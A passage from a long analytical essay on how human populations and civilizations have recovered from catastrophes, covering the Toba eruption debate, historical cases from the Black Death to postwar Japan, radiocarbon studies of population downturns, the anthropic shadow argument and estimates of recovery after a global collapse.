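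It would also be a very slow recovery. By the regrowth formula, 1,280 individuals growing at 0.2% a year would return to 98,000 in about 2,200 years. The population Hu and colleagues inferred stayed low for more than fifty times that long, so births and deaths must have been almost equal on average for thousands of generations. A lack of food in a cold, dry climate may have kept it from growing. The Chinese Academy of Sciences suggests that milder weather and the control of fire could have allowed it to grow again, but this is speculation.

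Even then, the effective size may not have returned to its old level for a very long time. In *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2026) estimate that it reached about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago, and they find similar sizes in other African groups. That was more than 600,000 years after the bottleneck supposedly ended, yet 30,000 is less than a third of the old level of 98,000 implied by the 2023 study. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods.

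These earlier humans lived by foraging and had no civilization to rebuild. Their survival would show that a small population can endure a passive hazard for a very long time if it already knows how to live off the land. It would provide no evidence about whether survivors can restore farming, cities or industry after losing them.

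## The Toba eruption and the claim that humans nearly died out

About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra produced the largest eruption of the past 2.6 million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that a haze of sulphur from the eruption dimmed the sun for several years, causing a volcanic winter that only a few thousand people survived. Later evidence counts heavily against this idea, though it is still popular. People went on living in South Africa, Ethiopia and probably India, and in East Africa the worst weather lasted less than two years.

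### Ambrose's hypothesis

Toba threw out between 2,800 and 5,300 cubic kilometres of rock in about two weeks, according to *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026). Tambora, another Indonesian volcano, threw out about 20 cubic kilometres in 1815. *Research shows humans thrived through Toba super-volcanic eruption* (Arizona State University, 2018) links Tambora to the "year without summer" that followed, when crops failed in Eurasia and North America.

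Ambrose reasoned that an eruption as large as Toba's could have killed most people outside a few warm refuges, mainly in equatorial Africa. Geneticists had already found signs that the human population was once very small and then grew quickly at some point in the last 100,000 years. A crash after Toba would explain why the population was so small before it grew.

The full hypothesis involves three cold periods in a row. Ambrose's 2003 reply to critics, *Did the super-eruption of Toba cause a human population bottleneck?*, describes them as a volcanic winter of about six years, a thousand years of extreme cold that the eruption apparently set off, and the early part of the last ice age. Together they lasted 11,500 years, or about 550 generations.

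The length is important because a short crash leaves almost no trace in DNA. By the same reasoning as for the older bottleneck, a population with an effective size of N loses this share of its genetic variety in t generations:

1 − e^(−t/2N)

| Effective population size | Variety lost in one generation | Variety lost in 550 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 9% |
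| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3% |

These figures are for the average difference between two copies of a stretch of DNA. Rare variants disappear faster. But Ambrose accepts that a six-year winter could have killed most people without greatly changing the genes of their descendants. DNA can therefore test the hypothesis of a long bottleneck, but it can't rule out a crash from which people recovered within a few generations. Ruling out a short crash requires evidence from sediments and campsites.

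### How cold and dry it became

Volcanic ash falls out of the air quickly, so most of the cooling after an eruption comes from sulphur. Estimates of how much sulphur Toba released range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, and ice cores suggest about 200 million. Cooling increases less than proportionally with the amount of sulphur, because droplets in a thick haze merge into larger ones that reflect less sunlight and fall sooner. Climate simulations give average global cooling of less than 1.5°C to about 4°C, depending on their assumptions, with most of it gone within six years. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* suggests that the main phase consisted of six eruptions over about 10,000 years, in which case the sulphur was not all released at once.

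Greenland's ice does record a cold period of more than a thousand years around this time. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith, in *The super-eruption of Toba, did it cause a human bottleneck?*, point out that other cold periods shortly before and after it were about as severe. Ambrose replied that this comparison relied on temperatures averaged over about 400 years, and that finer data show this period to be the longest and most consistently cold of its kind. But the northern hemisphere had started cooling a few hundred years before the eruption, according to research by Chad Yost and colleagues quoted in Hawks's *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*. Toba therefore can't have started the cold, though it may have deepened it.

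Yost's team studied plant remains and charcoal in mud from Lake Malawi, in the south of the East African Rift, and found very little change in vegetation after the eruption, although some forest high in the mountains died back. In the University of Arizona's *No Volcanic Winter in East Africa From Ancient Toba Eruption*, a team member says that a Toba population crash in Africa is "not a tenable idea". However, each sample covered several years of mud, so averaging could have hidden a severe drought of a year or two.

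Park and colleagues obtained much finer evidence from Lake Chala, a crater lake on the border between Kenya and Tanzania where two layers of mud form each year. In the cool, windy dry season, deep mixing brings up nutrients, and algae called diatoms bloom and leave a light layer. During the rest of the year, rain washes in soil and a dark layer forms. The team found a 0.3-millimetre-thick band of glass from Toba and examined about 450 years of mud around it.

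For about 260 years before the eruption, the light layers were faint or missing, which indicates a wet climate. The first light layer after the eruption is about 1.2 millimetres thick, and the dark layer that follows is unusually thin. The dry season was evidently cool or long, and the next rains were poor. By the third year the lake was mixing less deeply again, and Park and colleagues conclude that the acute effects lasted no more than about 18 months.

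The lake's sediment also puts a limit on how much the region cooled. Cooling of more than about 2°C would have mixed the water to the bottom and destroyed the sediment's fine layers, which survive. The chemical signals of mixing after Toba were about a quarter of the full range in the 450-year record. If they rose in proportion to the cooling, the eruption cooled the area by about 0.5°C at most. Light layers as thick as those after Toba also formed in some later decades that had no such eruption.

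This evidence comes from one lake near the equator, and conditions could have been worse elsewhere. The glass lies near the top of a dark layer, so the eruption probably happened in the northern winter, when winds would have carried more of the sulphur north. Thick ash also fell on parts of India. But Neanderthals were living in Europe at the time, in one of the coldest inhabited regions. Hawks notes that they show no obvious fall in numbers and survived for another 30,000 years.

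### Sites where people stayed

Archaeological dates this old are often wrong by thousands of years, so dates alone can't show whether people used a camp just before or just after the eruption. Archaeologists can instead check whether the camp's remains lie below or above Toba's volcanic glass, which is identifiable by its chemistry and probably fell within about two weeks.

*Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption* (Smith, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) reports glass from the eruption at Pinnacle Point, a rock shelter on South Africa's south coast almost 9,000 kilometres from the volcano, and at a nearby open-air site. The team had mapped the positions of more than 400,000 finds in the shelter. People kept using the shelter after the glass fell, and later used it more intensively. They also began making small blades from stone they had heated so that it was easier to work.

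But this coast was an unusually good place to survive a volcanic winter, because shellfish depend less on sunshine and rain than inland plants and game do. Smith and colleagues ask whether the people living there were the only humans left.

Shinfa-Metema 1, a site in the dry lowlands of north-west Ethiopia, suggests that people could survive the Toba eruption even far from the sea. They lived beside a river that shrank to pools in the dry season. After the eruption the dry season seems to have grown longer, and people ate more fish, which were easy to catch in the pools (University of Texas at Austin, *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*). Zimmer (2024) reports in the New York Times that the rains and the mammals returned after a few years and people went back to hunting. They may have used bows, since *Adaptive foraging behaviours in the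 Horn of Africa during Toba supereruption* (2024) identifies small stone points from the site as likely arrowheads.

Dhaba, in northern India, is much closer to Toba and less than a kilometre from substantial deposits of its ash. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people made the same kinds of tools there from about 80,000 to 65,000 years ago. In one method, called Levallois, they shaped a stone so that a flake of the desired form would come off. Levallois pieces make up 2.9% of the 719 artefacts from before the eruption and 3.0% of the 132 from after it.

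The evidence from Dhaba is weaker than the percentages make it look, since 3% of 132 is only four pieces. There may be fewer later artefacts because fewer people came, or just because the excavators dug through less of the later sediment. The closest dates on either side of the eruption are about 78,000 and 71,000 years ago, so people could have abandoned the place for centuries without leaving a visible gap. Clarkson and colleagues found six pieces of volcanic glass, but they can't rule out that researchers brought them in from nearby ash deposits. India has no human fossils from the period, so it is uncertain whether the toolmakers were *Homo sapiens*.

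If they were, they may have few or no descendants today. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* estimates that Indians last shared ancestors with sub-Saharan Africans about 54,000 years ago. If people already in India 20,000 years earlier had contributed much of that ancestry, the date should have been older. They could have survived Toba, then died out or lost their territory to newcomers much later.

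None of these sites can show how many people died, because a band that lost half its members but kept returning to the same shelter would leave much the same rubbish as before. But if only a few thousand people had survived worldwide, archaeologists would have been very unlikely to find traces of them at opposite ends of Africa, and perhaps in India too.

### A gap in south-east Arabia

One region does seem to have emptied. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (Bretzke, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares Buhais, a shelter in the United Arab Emirates, with Jebel Faya, a site about 15 kilometres away. People lived at Jebel Faya until about 80,000 years ago, and the next evidence of people in the area is at Buhais about 60,000 years ago. The stone tools there were made in a different way, which suggests that their makers were newcomers. Bretzke and colleagues think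 the earlier inhabitants may have died out and name Toba as a possible key factor.

A local extinction is plausible, but the connection to Toba depends on little more than timing. The gap lasted 20,000 years and seems to have begun several thousand years before the eruption. Mineral deposits in a cave in the region had stopped growing by about 78,000 years ago, a sign that the climate was already drying. Buhais also has no known occupation between about 59,000 and 35,000 years ago, or between 35,000 and 16,000, and Toba can't explain either gap. People came when springs and rivers were flowing, and they could have left rather than died when the water failed.

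Ambrose argues that archaeological sites from this period are scarce throughout Africa too. This could reflect a smaller population, but a dry ice-age climate could have caused that decline even without the eruption. The dates are also so uncertain that it is hard to tell which sites belong to the centuries just after the eruption.

Animals provide another test, though a weak one. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith found no mammal extinctions linked to Toba. Nine species of forest mammals, including four primates, survive on the Mentawai Islands, about 350 kilometres from the volcano, and live nowhere else. Ambrose replies that the islands were upwind and escaped the ash. A species can also lose most of its members without dying out, so the lack of extinctions doesn't rule out a severe crash.

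### The out-of-Africa founder effect

People whose ancestors left Africa have less genetic variety than Africans. Researchers now usually attribute this to a founder effect, which occurs when a small group starts a new population and brings only some of the old population's variants. Suppose that one in every 100 copies of a gene in Africa has a certain variant, and 50 people leave. Each person has two copies of the gene, so the chance that none of their 100 copies has the variant is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

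Fifty random migrants would still carry about 99% of the average genetic variety of the population they left, so leaving Africa explains only part of the loss. Most of the loss comes afterwards, if the new population stays small for many generations. Each group that moves on then takes a sample of what is left, so variety declines with distance from Africa.

A small group that migrates can have less genetic variety than the population it left, even if nobody dies. The people who stay behind keep their variety, and the world's population may even be growing. A worldwide crash would have reduced variety in Africa as well, and in the long version of Ambrose's hypothesis, that reduction began at the eruption.

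The genetic evidence fits a founder effect better. Yost and colleagues cite studies that increasingly date the sharpest bottleneck to about 50,000 years ago, more than 20,000 years after Toba, and attribute it to the migration out of Africa. In Africa the decline was milder and had begun by about 150,000 years ago. The estimates for the Luhya and Maasai of East Africa reach their lowest point 70,000 to 80,000 years ago, close to the eruption, but the effective size was still about 10,000. The estimates for the Yoruba of West Africa are lowest around 50,000 years ago. Some of the apparent decline may also come from changes in how separate groups mixed.

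In the 2003 reply, Ambrose accepted that small groups leaving Africa had probably caused two bottlenecks, but argued that a separate one had occurred in Africa shortly before. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith thought the African evidence fit a population that had been small for a long time before it grew better than one that had shrunk and then recovered. Hawks adds that we can infer little about when a population shrank from the date it started growing.

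Popular accounts sometimes say that Toba left only 10,000 people alive. That is close to humanity's usual long-run effective population size, so the figure is not evidence of a crash.

### Resistance without a recovery

If Toba had killed all but a few thousand people, it would be strong evidence that humanity can recover from very small numbers. But if most people survived, there was no large loss to recover from, and the eruption is evidence only that humanity can withstand a shock. A brief crash that left no trace in DNA remains possible, but it wouldn't be a useful precedent for recovery either, because nobody could say how many people died or how long the population took to recover.

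The sites show that foragers in several very different places could cope with a passive hazard that lasted a few years. The clearest recovery in the evidence is a small one at Shinfa-Metema, where people went back to hunting mammals once the rains returned.

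## What the recoveries had in common

West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output per person about ten years after surrendering, but western Europe did not make everyday pottery on the Roman scale again for perhaps nine centuries. The table compares the main cases, with the two disputed prehistoric ones last.

| Case | Main losses | What survived | Did the hazard end? | Outside help | Recovery of a named quantity |
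|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe after the Black Death | About 40% of people | Buildings, tools, farmland | Weakened, but plague returned until the early 18th century | None for the continent as a whole | Population: about 250 years |
| Egypt after the Black Death | A third or more of people, then irrigation | Soil, river, villages | Plague returned until 1894 | None known during the decline | Scale of irrigation works: by the 19th century |
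| Western Europe after Rome | State, long-distance trade, mass production | Farming, Church, local authority | Conquerors settled; plague stopped around 750 | Trade and skills from richer eastern neighbours | Everyday pottery: perhaps 900 years |
| Greece after about 1200 BC | Palaces, writing, perhaps 40–60% of people | Spoken language, farming | Cause disputed | Alphabet from the Phoenicians | Writing: three or four centuries |
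| Germany after 1648 | 20–40% of people, a third of urban wealth | Farmland, local government | War ended | About 40,000 Huguenots | Population: 70–80 years |
| Paraguay after 1870 | Probably 40–50% of people, most of the men | Farmland, an independent state | War ended; occupation until 1876 | Few immigrants | Population: under 30 years |
| Japan after 1945 | Almost half the buildings in 66 cities | Skills, three-quarters of physical wealth | War ended | About $2 billion in American aid | Output per person: about 11 years |
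| West Germany after 1945 | About 40% of homes in larger cities | Skills, most industrial plant | War ended; Allied limits eased from 1947 | American aid, refugee workers | Output per person: about 10 years |
| Vietnam's bombed districts | Lives, buildings, usable fields | Lightly bombed districts nearby | War ended; unexploded bombs remained | Extra state investment | Relative recovery of consumption: by 2002 |
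| Human ancestors about 900,000 years ago (disputed) | Perhaps 99% of effective population size | Foraging skills | Unknown | Unknown | Effective population size: perhaps still lower 600,000 years later |
| Toba, about 74,000 years ago (disputed) | Unknown, probably a small share of people | Foraging skills | Worst weather passed within a few years | None known | No measured loss to recover from |

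Seven conditions might explain the recoveries: the hazard ended or weakened, enough people survived, land and resources stayed usable, roads, buildings and machines survived, several groups held the necessary knowledge, unharmed neighbours helped, and nobody prevented rebuilding. The best way to test a condition is to find a place that lacked it. If the place recovered anyway, the condition was not necessary. Failures to recover are harder to interpret because several conditions were usually missing at once. Statistics can't separate the conditions either, because seven conditions, each present or absent, allow 128 combinations, and the table has only nine historical cases.

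### Buildings, machines and outside help

Surviving buildings and machines sped recovery but were not necessary. The atomic bomb flattened central Hiroshima, yet within five years the center was again the most crowded part of the city. Surviving buildings did not guarantee recovery either. Plague left Winchester's houses standing, but the city never recovered. *Medieval cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama) explains that the large cities of the Roman West lost their economic purpose when the empire fell. Their walls and streets were of little use without the trade and taxes that had supported the cities.

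Populations also recovered without much outside help. Europe as a whole had no unharmed neighbour that could help after the Black Death, and Paraguay attracted few immigrants. Both populations regrew mainly because births exceeded deaths. Outside help mattered more for single cities, which refilled with migrants, and for defeated industrial countries, which needed imported food and materials.

Help from neighbours also mattered more for lost skills. The Greeks adapted a foreign alphabet, and an English abbot fetched masons from Gaul. People could sometimes work out a lost technique themselves. Smeaton did so when he tested limes that set under water, but his tests came more than a thousand years after Rome's last giant concrete vaults.

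Knowledge needed several holders to survive, but populations could recover without it. Linear B died out with the palaces, while Latin survived among churchmen in many kingdoms. Greek farming communities grew again even though they had gone without writing for centuries.

### Survivors, land and time between disasters

The hazard did not have to end. Europe regained its population while plague was still returning, and Egypt rebuilt its irrigation works before plague left the country. But the outbreaks had to be mild enough, or far enough apart, for people to make up their losses in between. If an epidemic kills a share d of the population every T years, and the population otherwise grows at a yearly rate r, it grows in the long run only if

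r × T > −ln(1 − d)

A population growing 0.5% a year could lose up to 22% every fifty years without shrinking over time. Egypt had 28 outbreaks between 1349 and 1517, or one every six years on average. At the same growth rate, it could have lost only 3% in each outbreak without shrinking. Many of those outbreaks did not reach the whole country, but the difference in frequency helps explain how one region could recover from the same disease while another could not.

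A society needs some survivors to recover from within, but it is hard to tell from these cases how many, because none of the historical societies in the table certainly lost more than about half its people. More recent disasters are even less help. Jedwab and colleagues list the 1918 influenza, which killed 3–5% of the world's population, the Second World War, which killed 3.5%, and the Rwandan genocide, which killed 11% of the country's people. Places that lost far more, such as plague-stricken Trento, could draw people from elsewhere.

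The Americas are the main exception. European diseases killed between 75% and 90% of the population there, but this took about a century, so it differs from losing nine-tenths of a population in five years. The survivors were also losing their land and their states to European conquerors.

Usable land seems necessary for population and output to recover. Egypt's survivors had more land each but gained little from it while the canals were silted up. Later governments could dredge the canals, but people may have no way to restore land when the climate changes.

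### Recovery without opposition

In every historical case in the table, nobody who could have prevented the recovery was determined to do so. The Allies gave up their plan to limit German industry, and the armies that had ruined German towns went home after 1648. The conquerors of Roman provinces stayed, but they lived off what the land produced, so they gained from its recovery.

There is little evidence about what happens otherwise. Bombing kept the Leuna fuel plant almost idle in the last year of World War II. This is strong evidence that repeated attacks can prevent repairs from restoring production, but it covers only one factory for one year.

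The conquest of the Americas lasted far longer. Spain ruled most of its mainland colonies for about three centuries, and neither the Aztec nor the Inca state returned. Yet the native population of central Mexico began to grow again in the seventeenth century, under Spanish rule. The conquerors wanted labour and taxes, so they had reasons to keep people alive while preventing them from regaining political control. Disease, forced labour and the loss of land occurred at the same time, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the conquerors' opposition to recovery.

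Political recovery therefore probably requires the absence of a determined opponent, but these cases test that condition least. The same problem affects the post-war recoveries. West Germany and Japan both had peace, skilled workers, American aid and their conquerors' permission within a few years of one another, so comparing them cannot show how either would have fared with only three of the four. Egypt differed from Europe in its irrigation, its landholding rules and how often plague returned.

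Expectations may have helped central Hiroshima refill, and they could have affected other recoveries too. Takeda and Yamagishi reviewed earlier research and found that wartime destruction usually had only temporary effects on where people lived and worked, while other shocks often had lasting ones. They think people tend to expect a return to normal after a war and so go back. Five of the nine historical cases in the table are wars, which could make recovery look easier than it usually is. However, most plague-hit cities also caught up, without a war or a reconstruction plan to make people expect recovery.

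### Riris and colleagues' 154 downturns

A larger sample could help separate causes that can't be separated with only nine cases. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, by Riris, Silva and colleagues, covers 154 population downturns over 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics.

Few of these populations left written records, so the team used radiocarbon dates. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal or bone from how much of that carbon remains. Each result is a range of possible years. Adding up the ranges for a whole region gives a curve that should be higher for periods when more people were burning wood and eating animals. The team merged dates from the same site that were within 50 radiocarbon years of each other, to stop a few heavily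 studied sites from dominating the curve.

They then fitted a model of steady exponential growth to each region and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. (The Near East and Italy each needed two periods of growth.) They defined a downturn as more than ten years in which the real curve stayed below the band containing 90% of the simulated results.

Two scores describe each downturn. Let b be the height of the curve at the start, x its lowest point and e its height at the end. Then

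resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose the curve falls from 100 to 60 and is back at 90 when the downturn ends. Resistance is 1 − 80/140, or 0.43, and resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. Resistance would be close to 1 if the population hardly shrank. Resilience would be 1 if the population returned exactly to its starting level and 0 if it stayed at its lowest point.

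In about a third of the downturns, the curve fell by more than half. The median resilience was 0.64, so the typical population had made up about 78% of its fall by the end of the downturn. But 133 of the 154 downturns ended with the curve still below its starting level, and a new downturn often interrupted the recovery.

The median downturn lasted 98 years. Only 48 downturns lasted between 100 and 500 years, the range Jehn's summary gives for most recoveries. Another 47 lasted 50 years or less, and 29 lasted more than 500. The longest delay, 2,070 years, is how long the Near Eastern curve took to reach its lowest point after an abrupt climate change 8,200 years ago, not how long it took to recover.

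The frequency of downturns was the best predictor of both scores, accounting for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than people who lived from the sea or mixed farming with foraging. Riris and colleagues conclude that farming made populations more vulnerable but also gave them more practice at coping. They speculate that survivors learned more about their surroundings, strengthened their ties with other groups and built more infrastructure.

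This result is weaker than it looks because of how the study defines frequency. According to its methods section, frequency is a downturn's place in the region's sequence divided by that downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn therefore has a frequency of 100 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 500. This makes short downturns count as frequent even if the region had been stable for millennia beforehand. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so part of the link between frequency and resistance may come from the definition.

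The resilience score is also misleadingly low when a population grows well past its old level. If the curve falls from 100 to 60 and then rises to 150, resilience is 80/90 − 1, or −0.11, which is lower than the score for no recovery. Eleven downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean had negative scores for this reason, though Riris and colleagues accept that populations in these regions recovered faster than normal. Korea also had the lowest frequency of downturns, so its low scores could have strengthened the apparent link between frequency and recovery. The statistical model allows for differences between regions, which reduces this risk.

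The study also cannot compare passive hazards with adversaries. Resistance and resilience did not differ detectably between downturns with environmental, cultural and mixed causes, but these broad categories do not isolate war or conquest. The team found no clear cause for 65 downturns.

### Radiocarbon dates as a measure of population

In 1987, the archaeologist John Rick introduced the use of radiocarbon dates as a guide to past population, according to *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP*. The method assumes, as *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* points out, that people left behind carbon in proportion to their numbers and that the dated samples are a random selection of what they left.

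Both assumptions can fail. A family that moves camp ten times a year leaves more hearths than one that moves twice. *Late Glacial rapid climate change and human response in the Westernmost Mediterranean* cites research from Italy and France in which changes in mobility altered the number of radiocarbon dates. Riris and colleagues link 20 of their downturns to changes in mobility, so some of those downturns may reflect a change in how people moved, without any fall in population.

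Archaeologists don't choose samples at random either. They date more material from regions with well-funded universities and periods that interest them. Older material is also more likely to have rotted or washed away, which can make a stable population look like a growing one. Researchers can correct for this loss, but *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* acknowledges that not everyone accepts the standard correction.

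It is also unclear what one date represents, a problem raised in *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. It might come from a single meal or from a building that sheltered fifty people for a generation. Merging dates from the same site avoids some double counting, but a town of thousands may then count for little more than a hamlet. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, a study of the Andes, says its merging may underrepresent large and urban sites. It justifies using dates because no other measure of population is as readily available for large regions and long periods.

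### Norse Greenland and the choice of cases

People looking for examples of recovery tend to choose places they already know recovered. The Norse settlements in Greenland did not recover. About 500 to 1,500 settlers arrived from Iceland around 985 and founded an eastern and a western settlement. Their combined population peaked at up to 3,000, according to *The dahliagram*. The western settlement emptied between 1350 and 1400, and the last inhabitants of the eastern one left or died around 1450. Scandinavians did not settle in Greenland again until 1721.

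Norse Greenland lacked several of the conditions for recovery. The climate cooled from the mid-thirteenth century, and the cold became more persistent after 1400. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* describes longer winters, more summer sea ice and a rising sea that covered fields near the coast. The Norse relied increasingly on food from the sea. This protected them when crops failed but, as Riris and colleagues point out, left them more vulnerable to long-term cooling.

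Their links with Europe weakened too. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* describes how the Greenlanders exported walrus ivory and paid church tithes in it. *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic* notes that from the 1250s they faced competition from Novgorod, a Russian fur-trading power. After Greenland submitted to the Norwegian king in the early 1260s, an embargo stopped foreigners from trading north and west of Bergen.

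Researchers have also considered conflict with the Thule Inuit, who were spreading south at the time, as a possible cause. But a settlement could apparently fail to recover without any adversary set on destroying it. The Inuit remained in Greenland, so the island was still habitable for people with other skills. Some of the Norse may simply have moved to Iceland or Norway, in which case the settlements were lost without everyone in them dying.

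Adding Greenland to the table makes recovery look less certain, but it can't show how often settlements fail, because it was included for having failed. It is better to choose the sample before looking at the outcome. Jedwab and colleagues did this with plague-hit cities by starting from places that existed in 1300, so their sample includes cities that never recovered. Riris and colleagues excluded studies that reported no downturns, but they didn't select on whether populations recovered. Their sample is therefore a poor guide to how common downturns were, but the exclusion should distort their estimates of recovery much less.

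### The anthropic shadow

People can only study pasts in which some of their ancestors survived. Other people could find the ruins of Norse Greenland, but nobody would be left to record the extinction of humanity. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes dangerous events look rarer than they are. The title refers to the past catastrophes that we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence.

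Let P be the chance of an enormous eruption in some period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives it. The probability that an eruption happened, given that people are still here, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening (P), and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also remain on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times that. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't use history to gain any confidence about the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

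They apply the argument to hazards estimated mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid the problem. For example, astronomers can count nearby stars whether or not one has ever destroyed a planet like ours. One of the eruptions they discuss is Toba, which they thought might have left only about 1,000 survivors. That figure is disputed, but the argument does not depend on it.

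Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. Survivors should expect to find only 5.5 eruptions if they already know that P is 0.5. But people who study the past start with the number of eruptions they found and want to estimate P.

Suppose humanity has survived eleven periods and finds one eruption in its past. Keep Q at 0.1 and compare two possible values of P, 1/2 and 1/11. Surviving that long is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency of one eruption in eleven periods is a good guide to P. Thomas calls it base-rate neglect to ignore the evidence that survival provides about the danger.

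Thomas also argues that it doesn't matter whether we could have observed something different. In a thought experiment, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Both know the full history of Earth's eruptions. Jill could have watched life on Earth end, so she can take the record at face value. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack. That has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

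If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural extinction is unlikely in any one year. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times as likely with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million as with a risk of 7 in 100,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who made this comparison in 2019, worried that it might be biased because intelligent observers may need a long safe period to evolve. Thomas replies that we learned about this safe period from fossils and other evidence, and that it is evidence of a low risk even if we could not have existed without it.

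The reply depends on how people should reason from their own existence when the event in question affects how many people ever live, which philosophers dispute. Thomas holds that, without first settling that question, we should match our expectations to known chances, as we do with coins. Others reject the shadow with different arguments. *Against Anthropic Shadow* compares the shadow to the case of a planet where a catastrophe kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives a Cold War example that starts with even odds that the nuclear risk was high, leaving humanity a 1% chance of survival, or low, leaving it a 90% chance. Having survived, people should put the probability that the risk was high at only 1.1%.

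Neither side can learn much about Q from so few near-extinctions. Even if Toba had threatened everyone, humanity's survival would be nine times as likely with a Q of 0.9 as with a Q of 0.1, which is modest evidence.

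## Would recovery follow a worldwide collapse?

The few researchers who have tried to estimate the chances of recovery think it is likely, or at least possible, but their estimates of how long it would take range from a century to 33,000 years. They have very little evidence, because a civilizational collapse, as EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* defines it, affects essentially the entire world, and that has never happened. When Greece lost writing and Britain lost the potter's wheel, people elsewhere kept both. No industrial society has had to start again from nothing either. West Germany and Japan rebuilt with their own engineers and with imports from countries whose factories were still running.

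Modern global setbacks have been small. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill reports that world output fell only four times in the past century: in the early 1930s, in 1945–46, in 2009 and in 2020. Other figures show six falls since 1960, with output recovering within two years each time. These figures are reassuring about recessions but provide little evidence about whether humanity would recover from losing nine-tenths of its population.

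### MacAskill's and Ord's case for recovery

MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. The roughly 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, and they would have crops, tools and books that people then lacked. The researcher Matthew van der Merwe objects that the comparison is imperfect, and MacAskill agrees. A population that shrinks to a given size may fare worse than one that grew to it, just as an adult who shrank to 20 kilograms would die, though a six-year-old can be healthy at that weight.

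Many survivors would know how to farm. About two billion people in developing countries live on farms of less than two hectares. Australia grows about six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times. At least 230,000 libraries are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

The philosopher Toby Ord is also fairly optimistic. In *The precipice* (2020), he counts unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world permanently without civilization, as one of three kinds of existential catastrophe, along with extinction and permanent dystopia. But he thinks a nuclear winter is unlikely to cause one. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* quotes his argument that attackers would probably not target New Zealand or south-east Australia, and that the sea would protect both from the worst of the cold.

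If one region keeps its civilization, the collapse is not complete, and other regions can learn from the survivors. But New Zealand, for example, could feed its people for decades and still lose much of its technical capacity, because it imports most of its machinery and medicines.

### Rodriguez's estimate, step by step

Luisa Rodriguez tried to quantify recovery, starting from a severe case in which survivors lose both industry and farming and have to live by hunting and gathering.

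The first step in recovery would be to farm again. After the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world began farming independently, within about 5,000 years of one another. Rodriguez infers from this that people readily take up farming in a stable climate, and expects survivors to return to it within years.

Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Rodriguez treats it as an event that is equally likely to occur in any year, so the chance that it has happened within t years of the start of farming is

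1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait. The best guess for m is 10,000 years, about how long it actually took. The pessimistic version supposes that Britain was lucky, and that only one in ten re-runs of history would have industrialized so soon. That makes m about 90,000 years.

Rodriguez then estimates how much faster or slower progress would be the second time.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
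|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and remembered knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of them multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by 90 gives a recovery time of roughly 100 years, and dividing it by 2.7 gives roughly 3,700 years. For 90,000 years, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 33,000 years.

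The result depends heavily on how much institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, speed up recovery, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. If institutions and values made no difference, the slowest estimate would rise from 33,000 years to about 165,000. Another problem with the long estimates is that books could not speed up a recovery that took 33,000 years unless people kept recopying them. Rodriguez expects books to last centuries at most, and only in dry climates.

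The last step asks whether humanity would survive long enough. If natural disasters have a constant yearly chance of 1 in 870,000 of causing extinction, the probability of lasting T years is

P = e^(−T/870,000)

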